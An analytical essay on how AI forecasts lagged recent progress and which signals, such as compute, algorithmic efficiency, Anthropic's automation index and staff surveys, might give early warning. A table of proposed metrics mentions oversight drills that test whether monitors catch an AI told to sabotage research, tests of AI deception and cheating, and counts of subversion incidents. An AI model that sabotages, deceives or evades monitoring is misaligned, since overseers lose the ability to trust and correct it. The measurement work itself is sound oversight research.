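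The institute's report originally presented this figure as though experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. After a forum writer known as titotal criticized the wording, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The share of the panel that an expert expects to vote for a scenario can differ greatly from the probability the expert gives that scenario. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance of rapid progress and expects 70% of the panel to vote for that scenario if it happens, and 3% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 3%, or about 23%. Another expert who is sure that progress will be moderate would give the same answer if they expected 23% of the panel to vote for rapid progress by mistake. The share and the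 probability are guaranteed to match only if the whole panel is certain to vote for the right scenario.

Tying the question to a vote was a reasonable way to make a vague scenario scorable, but the reporting was mistaken, which matters when comparing LEAP with other surveys. Even a change between waves would be ambiguous, because panelists might revise their view of AI or only their view of how other panelists will vote. Also asking experts for their own probability would separate the two.

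### Answers that were 21 months old

Survey answers go stale, and the resulting error grows with the time between collecting them and using them. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, about 21 months later. Grace had described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Surveys don't have to take this long to publish, since the 2023 results appeared as a preprint within three months.

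Respondents answered in the month OpenAI released the full version of o1. By September 2026, the record on Epoch AI's index had risen by about 20 points. Between the last two rounds, which were 14 months apart, the forecast date for machines doing every task became five years earlier. If forecasts kept changing at that rate, the date would have become another seven or eight years earlier before publication, reaching about 2034. Nobody knows whether it did, but the possible error is larger than the five-year change the new round reported.

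The researchers whose answers produced the 2042 date had answered about ten months before the latest speed-up began, but a reader who saw the date in September 2026 could easily assume they had experienced it. LEAP questions its panel monthly, which shortens only the wait before people can answer. How much sooner its results showed the speed-up depends on which questions the panel repeated and how quickly the institute published the answers.

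## How far behind events were the forecasts?

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. By his reckoning, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he was also assessing his own forecasts.

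The table shows five misses as dates, which are easier to compare than scores on different scales.

| Forecast | Who made it | Expected by | Happened by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion | Superforecasters | End of 2026 | July 2026 |
| A model has an 80% time horizon of 3 hours | General public | End of 2026 | May 2026 |
| A model scores 32% on FrontierMath | Todd | End of 2026 | End of 2025 |
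| A model scores 33% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro | Median expert | End of 2030 | End of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel. He expected a score of 97% in 2030, and models reached 94% in September 2026.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert, answering in November or December 2025, expected a top score of 14% in 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five while the previous leaders had each solved one. "Five years early" overstates a difference of four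 problems, especially since the standard error of such a score is about 12 percentage points. But Todd, whose own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which is too far above 14% for the small sample to explain.

Forecasts of AI use were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%.

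How accurate company leaders' forecasts appear depends on who selects them. Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead usually happened within six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which collects the most prominent public predictions, counts one correct forecast among the five that have been settled. The other four predicted faster change than occurred, such as AI replacing radiologists. One of the boldest forecasts, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, is still unresolved. A researcher writing in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance.

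### The mathematics forecast

AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In December 2024, the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

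The previous round was slightly closer. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in 2023 expected this milestone in 27 years, which points to 2050. If both figures come from the same calculation, researchers moved this date about four years later while moving their date for machines doing every task five years earlier. A survey's headline date can thus move in the right direction even as its forecast for a particular skill gets worse.

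The LEAP panel came closer still. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this one result doesn't show that the panel's probabilities were unreasonable. The experts also disagreed widely, and a quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030.

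In their written reasons, panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. That is a sensible base rate for human mathematicians, but it provides little information about how AI would perform.

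Some forecasts were low partly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which several panelists thought almost ruled out 2027. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was even stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. People who gave late dates on such questions may have been less wrong about AI's mathematical ability than they seem.

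### Overtaken before the survey closed

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

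These medians are consistent with the old trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and 31 December means doubling every 216 days, close to METR's long-run doubling time of 212 days since 2019. In January, METR had published a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, 1.5 hours would have grown to about 11 hours by the end of the year. The comparison is approximate because both of METR's figures refer to the 50% horizon. The match also doesn't prove that panelists extended the old trend, since they could have reached a similar median for other reasons. But the typical forecast did not reflect the faster rate, even though METR had reported it almost three months earlier. Todd predicted 6 hours, which implies doubling about every four months from the same starting point.

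A model that could beat the record panelists were predicting also already existed. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in early April, before the survey opened, but METR had not yet measured it. Panelists could have forecast better by estimating Mythos's score than by extending the trend on the chart. METR had few sufficiently hard tasks left by then, so the exact figure of 3 hours 6 minutes deserves little weight. Even if it were off by a sizeable amount, the median forecasts would still look low, with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

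In answer to another question, the median expert predicted that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Combined with the forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the expert date implies that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to more than two years. The two medians may not reflect any one person's view, but there is little reason in METR's data to expect such a slowdown.

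Superforecasters were more aggressive than experts here, contrary to their reputation. They had been much more cautious than experts in a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the tournament's questions concerned AI results that have since happened, to which experts had given an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. The gap was widest in relative terms for a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Experts had given it 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

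One possible explanation is that superforecasters revise their views more readily. The institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts electricity, a "technology of the century", at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

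These movements are small for a nine-month period that included the start of a major speed-up. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Large falls were nearly as common as large rises, so much of the individual movement may be noise. The question also measures recognition lag only roughly, because a panelist could conclude that AI is improving twice as fast and still expect it to matter about as much as electricity in 2040.

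### Forecasts that were right, or too fast

Some forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, what the best scores would be at the end of that year. The AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media.

| Benchmark | Best score before the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
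|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The respondents were far from typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The timing also helped those who answered late, because OpenAI announced scores for its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. Later respondents saw that jump first and then forecast a year without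 another jump of that size.

The same group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

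The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake. It describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August.

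The result depends on the method. Averaging categories of prediction puts the pace of progress at 58% to 66% of the forecast pace, while the median of the individual predictions is 84%. For METR's 80% horizon, the pace was 104% of what a central run of the original model implied but only 66% of what the published graph showed, because the graph contained an error. The scenario's forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was clearly too high, as the best model scored 74.5%. Its forecast of OpenAI's 2025 revenue was slightly too low, and its later revenue forecasts were much too low. For September 2026, it forecast revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

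The scenario was nonetheless one of the more accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison. It also described the course its authors thought most likely, in which events came earlier than their median dates. Progress soon outpaced their formal forecasts, however. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

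Forecasts of small early economic effects have held up. Todd and most other forecasters expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and AI has not changed GDP or employment much. Chivers (2026) reports in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that economists have largely doubted AI's effect on jobs so far, with many blaming high interest rates for rising graduate unemployment. It is too early to judge longer-term forecasts. In a survey by Ezra Karger and others, summarized in Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, respondents expected a moderate pace of AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth over the next five years.

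These successes are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. People who underestimate AI's abilities will also tend to expect small economic effects, and they will be right if companies adopt AI slowly. A correct forecast therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster anticipated slow adoption or underestimated AI's progress.

### Bio Anchors: a good structure with a bad input

A forecast can fail because its model of the world is wrong, or because someone put a wrong number into a reasonable model. The best-known example in AI is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, based on quantities such as the computing capacity of the brain, and then when developers would have that much. It measured computation as *effective compute*, which grows when companies buy more computing power or when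 better algorithms achieve more with the same amount. Its central estimate for when developers would have enough was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the structure of Cotra's forecast was sound but one input was wrong. Cotra closely predicted how fast companies would increase spending and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%.

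That mistake can shift a forecast by about six years. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times more effective compute than developers have, and that computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's data. Closing the gap then takes about 18 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year, but less than 12 if they improve by 200%.

Cotra's figure was so low for two reasons. Her main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then reduced this rate because she reasoned that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on general AI. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any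 other main part of the model.

The assessment of the model's structure is more tentative. Growth in effective compute has driven progress since 2020, as the model assumed. It is still unknown whether the brain is a good guide to how much compute is required, and *Astral Codex Ten* relies partly on a subjective impression of how far AI has come.

A forecast can fail because its parameters or its model were wrong, and it isn't always possible to tell which soon afterwards. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They considered both explanations but reached no firm conclusion.

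### Why forecasters lagged

One of the two reasons Todd gives for his own errors is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Cotra did something similar in January 2026, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. But METR's March 2025 estimate that the horizon had recently been doubling every 104 days would have given about 73 hours. Weighting the two growth rates equally gives about 37 hours, so her median was much closer to the long-run trend. After METR's very uncertain February estimate of about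 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra concluded that 24 hours was too low and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

Averaging the old and new trends is a reasonable way to limit error. If the new trend has an even chance of lasting, a forecast halfway between the two will probably be wrong, but by less than a forecast that follows the wrong trend. But each new model that fits the faster trend is evidence that it will last, so the forecaster should give that trend more weight each time. Someone who keeps using the halfway point will fall further behind with every release.

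Todd's other reason is that he read S-shaped benchmark curves too much like straight lines, and didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step in capability as one from 10% to 20%. From 4%, four more steps of two points each lead to 12%, whereas four more equal steps in capability lead to about 42%.

This mistake matters most on new, hard benchmarks, where scores are low. It explains less about FrontierMath in 2026, where the choice of starting point made far more difference than the shape of the curve. Between o3's announcement and the end of 2025, the record rose from 24% to 40.7%. Another step of the same size on the S-curve gives 60% by the end of 2026, compared with 57% on a straight line. If the forecaster instead starts from the 2% that models scored just before o3, the S-curve gives 96%.

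Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, but others kept being surprised. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher describes finding Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 well above expectations, and then Opus 4.6 above expectations again. A forecaster who has fully adjusted to the first surprise should be as likely to find the next model disappointing as impressive. Two surprises in a row could be bad luck, but a long run in one direction means the forecaster is adjusting too little. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, made this complaint about the revisions people made to their forecasts in November 2026, many of which looked to him like corrections for earlier failures to update.

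Mechanical extrapolation does not reliably correct late forecasts, because after a shift it works only if someone has already decided which trend is current. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, but many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, where such a rule is hard to beat.

### How many surprises were there?

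A long list of misses in one direction is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it would be if they were independent. If each of five independent forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all five being too low would be 1 in 32. But the same few models set the records in mathematics, coding and time horizons, and Epoch AI suggests that a common underlying capability may explain why scores on such tests rise together. If the errors on five questions have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, they provide about as much information as 1.3 independent questions. Much of the record may therefore be one surprise, that the faster trend continued, counted several times. Revenue is somewhat more separate because it also depends on what customers will pay.

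Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. AI researchers' forecasts haven't always lagged behind events either. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey with events and judged the forecasts, taken as a whole, "just right". The lag may therefore be specific to the recent speed-ups.

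Many of the graders have a stake in the result. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, a scenario they co-wrote. All three published results unflattering to themselves, which is reassuring, and Lifland and Kokotajlo also released a spreadsheet of every prediction.

In early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench test by 2028. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gave a misleading impression of the full report. The institute announced in July that AI had probably matched superforecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with a company that builds AI forecasters. People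 who extended trend lines had expected AI to pass the best humans in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

Grading forecasts before their deadline also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. If a forecaster expects a score of 32% by December and a model reaches 40% in March, the forecast is already wrong, but a forecast of 99% can't be proved too high until December, however unlikely it looks. Todd wrote in October 2026, when several forecasts for the end of the year could be proved too low but not too high. His own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high, but nobody could confirm that before 31 December.

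## Which signals might move before benchmark scores do?

Benchmark scores come near the end of a long process in which a company raises money, buys computing power, looks for better training methods, trains a model, tests it and releases it. A change at an early stage could be visible months before the scores are. To be useful as a warning, an early signal needs a plausible link to faster progress and a record of moving before a past shift. Most candidate signals have a plausible link, but hardly any have such a record.

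### Compute and money

Chip sales and data centre construction could give a year or more of notice before benchmark scores change, because companies order chips and build data centres well before they train models on them. More computing power lets developers train larger models or train them for longer, which has tended to improve performance predictably.

A change in pace caused by compute alone would be easy to notice. Compute grows 3.6-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms threefold (see the previous section), so effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace would require squaring that growth rate, to about 117-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, compute would have to grow 39-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, the pace would fall by more than half. Chip supply is therefore a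 better warning of a slowdown than of a speed-up.

Compute doesn't seem to explain either of the recent speed-ups. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs compute too, but a company can shift chips to it from other training without buying more. For the speed-up that began late in 2025, Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause at that company. This is only one company, but tracking its compute would have given no warning of the speed-up.

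Investment comes one step earlier because it pays for the chips. Investors risk their own money and may know things the public doesn't, but they also respond to forecasts. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, an observation about chips that became an industry target and partly fulfilled itself. If optimistic forecasts attract funding, a rise in investment may only show that forecasters had already become more optimistic.

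Revenue can pay for the next generation of models, and it shows whether customers find the current ones useful. But customers mostly pay for models already on sale, so revenue usually follows capability. It can also jump because of a price change or a sales campaign.

Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends, capital investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as highly robust signals of when human-level AI might arrive. Scaling laws (the regular relationships between compute, data and performance) get a medium rating, while specific dates and forecasts of economic impact get a low one. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict or whether they reveal changes of pace. For example, a compute trend that rises smoothly for ten years is a good reason to expect progress, but it can't show when progress sped up.

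### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers often try a new training method on small models before using it in an expensive training run. A company could therefore notice that its methods were improving faster before it had a better model.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the yearly percentage fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. A 50% fall means efficiency has doubled. If the pace of improvement then doubles, efficiency rises fourfold in a year and the fall is 75%. If the pace doubles again, efficiency rises 16-fold, but the fall is only 94%. A shift is easier to detect in the logarithm of efficiency, because the logarithm's yearly growth doubles whenever the pace does.

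Some methods help more at larger scales, which makes the cause of an efficiency gain hard to identify. The paper cites a comparison between transformers, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformers were 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much. A developer who only scaled up could therefore seem to have found a better algorithm. Efficiency also doesn't measure the best achievable score, since the compute needed to score 50% could keep falling while the record stayed at 75%.

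Outsiders estimate efficiency from the scores of released models, so their estimates can't move before those scores do. Only a company's own experiments could show a change earlier.

### Fourteen ways to track research automation

AI systems that take on more of AI research could help build better successors, which could then take on even more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics for this process and its consequences.

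| Metric | What it records | What it helps to track |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | AI scores on tasks such as replicating papers and choosing ideas | Automation, progress |
| 2. Team comparisons | Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on research tasks | Automation, progress, oversight |
| 3. Oversight drills | How often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | Oversight |
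| 4. Misbehaviour tests | AI systems' tendency and ability to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Oversight |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Automation, progress |
| 6. Staff surveys | Reported use of AI and gains in productivity | Automation, progress, oversight |
| 7. Major decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Automation, oversight |
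| 8. Researchers' time | Time spent on each activity, logged by software | Automation, oversight |
| 9. Defects | Share of AI-generated work with faults, by level of review | Oversight |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Oversight |
| 11. Researchers | Headcount, seniority and spread of performance | Automation, progress, oversight |
| 12. Compute use | Division of compute among research activities | Automation |
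| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Automation |
| 14. Permissions | Actions AI may take with and without human approval | Automation, oversight |

Only five of the 14 indicators bear directly on the pace of progress. Research tests are the easiest to run, and the paper calls them a leading indicator of the potential for automation. However, they mostly cover software engineering and leave out the vague goals and slow feedback of real projects, so rising scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how close it is.

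Changes in the organizational metrics could have causes other than automation. If a company spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on researchers, its capital share is 75%. That share would rise if AI replaced staff, but also if chips became more expensive or investors paid for a larger data centre. Headcount might even rise at a company that is automating quickly, because AI may make each researcher more valuable until automation is complete.

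How researchers spend their time is more direct evidence. If they spend fewer hours writing code and more hours directing AI systems and checking the results, the way they do research has changed. But a new company priority could also change how they use their time, and using software to track their hours raises privacy problems.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives a direct estimate of how much of the company's research AI does. It also covers the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute.

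The prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

The 26% figure for August 2026 mentioned in the first section is the share of work at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

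Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. This is much cheaper than having researchers read thousands of records, and it allows frequent updates. But Anthropic is using Claude to evaluate its own product, and the model might overstate Claude's contribution or miss human thinking that nobody wrote down.

Suppose the rating model wrongly put a tenth of lower-level work at AL4. If the reported share was 26%, the true share would be about 18%. The same error rate in February would have produced a reading of about 10% even if Claude led none of the work, but the index was below 1%. An error rate that high must therefore have grown since February, perhaps because there is now more borderline work to misjudge. This makes the rise more credible than the exact level, provided that Anthropic used the same method and similar records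 for both months.

Outsiders can't yet check either figure. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's proposal, Park (2026) writes that this would require a method shared by different companies and a test of the rating model by a third party or another company's model. Having people rate a random sample of the same records would be a good start.

Even an accurate index can make steady change look sudden, because AL4 is a threshold. Suppose AI's role across tasks follows a bell curve that moves up at a constant speed. If the share of tasks above the threshold goes from 1% to 26% in six months, it will reach about 85% in the next six without any acceleration. The steep rise since February is therefore good evidence that Claude is doing more of the work, but weak evidence that automation is speeding up.

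The timing is a more serious problem for early warning. The latest speed-up began late in 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. Automation may have helped to sustain the speed-up, but this measure of automation rose only after the speed-up had begun. The share of work at AL3 or above must have started to rise earlier, so a lower threshold might give more notice, though we can't estimate how much more from one company and one speed-up.

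Models' research judgment might also change before the share of AI-led work does, since staff are unlikely to hand over whole tasks to a model that makes poor choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The break *TasteVal* found in its own test of research judgment falls within that period. However, two readings can't show whether the improvement sped up, or whether it came before or after the improvement in general capability.

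### Staff reports of productivity

Staff surveys are cheap and could show a change long before a model's release, but people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

A randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 showed that programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, that means they took 119 minutes but thought they had taken 80, overstating their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

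In an earlier survey by Anthropic, staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. A reported gain of that size is within the range of error that METR found. If they overstated their speed as much as METR's programmers did, their true gain would have been roughly zero, though that estimate is probably too low because Anthropic's staff did different work with newer tools.

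METR's newer data are weak evidence of a real speed-up. It began a second trial in August 2025, and in February 2026 it reported that programmers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited programmers took 4% less. Both 95% intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the speed-up, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks on which they expected it to help most. Recruiting people to work without AI gets harder as it becomes more useful. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

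In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and cited its own earlier findings that calibrated answers are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

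METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key areas. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Asking staff whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect such acceleration. METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would change earlier.

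This bias can change, which makes it a bigger problem for detecting a shift than a constant bias would be. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that people may overrate a new tool at first and later underrate it as their expectations rise. They may also stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it, and so leave the time saved out of their answers.

### Why more code need not mean faster research

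A company can measure how much of its code AI writes without asking anyone for an opinion. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a large majority of the code added to its products and systems. Yet it did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

This is partly because coding is only one step in research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 40 of them go to writing code. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes 70 days, which is about 1.4 times as fast overall. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would take 60 days. Those days might go to choosing ideas, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean.

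AI also changes which work people do. When code takes little effort to produce, staff ask for charts, extra tests and small tools that they would never have written themselves. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to measuring the fraction of work that AI does for this reason. If AI adds 300 hours of such work to a team's existing 100 hours, AI's share rises from zero to 75%, although the team's main research may be no faster.

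Counting lines of code exaggerates the productivity gain further, because longer code isn't necessarily better. TokenFeed, a news site, reports that Anthropic thought an eightfold gain measured this way was almost certainly an overstatement. In a survey, 130 employees put their gain at fourfold, and the company believed the true figure was somewhat lower.

How much a fourfold productivity gain would speed up AI progress is disputed, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very hard to believe and guesses that progress would double if every researcher worked five times as fast. By its understanding, a model by the AI Futures Project, the group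 behind *AI 2027*, puts the figure at about eight times.

The table shows what these estimates imply for a fourfold gain, assuming that each doubling of researchers' speed multiplies progress by the same factor and that Anthropic's measure of productivity is equivalent to working speed.

| Source of the estimate | Researchers' speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if researchers are four times as fast |
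|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 1.8 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project | 8-fold | 1.6 times as fast |
| Anthropic | about 40-fold | 1.3 times as fast |

The same survey result could therefore mean a modest change or a near-doubling of the pace of progress. To find out which, researchers would have to go beyond surveys and measure how much the pace depends on labour and how much on compute, for example by giving similar teams different amounts of each.

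### Milestones and artificial canaries

Another approach is to watch for abilities that would make further progress easier. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone developed this idea in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. They proposed asking experts which abilities AI still lacked and drawing arrows from each one to the abilities that depended on it. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a canary, because achieving it could lead to progress in several areas.

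Their illustration for human-level AI identified flexible memory and symbol-like representations as possible canaries, or early warning signs. Both examples show the method's weakness, since experts can disagree about whether a system has such an ability, and AI may reach the later abilities by a route that isn't on the graph. The method is still useful because it makes experts state beforehand which advances they expect to matter, and why.

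More recent milestones are closer to the daily work of AI laboratories. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, starting with AI that is very good at coding. The interviewers divided it into three stages:

1. AI tools speed up all researchers, but human oversight limits the pace.
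2. AI completes parts of a research project alone while people set the direction.
3. AI carries out whole cycles of research.

Anthropic's August figures suggest that much of its work had reached the second stage and none had reached the third. In four of the interviews, researchers also proposed measuring progress by task length, from software tasks of one to two hours at the time to research projects of more than 40 hours.

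These stages are easier to recognize than flexible memory, but passing one doesn't show that the pace has changed unless its date can be compared with an earlier forecast. If researchers expected the second stage to arrive two years after the first and it took one, progress was faster than they thought. Relying on milestones alone can also mean noticing a change late, since the 2024 speed-up seems to have begun before its obvious landmark, the first reasoning models.

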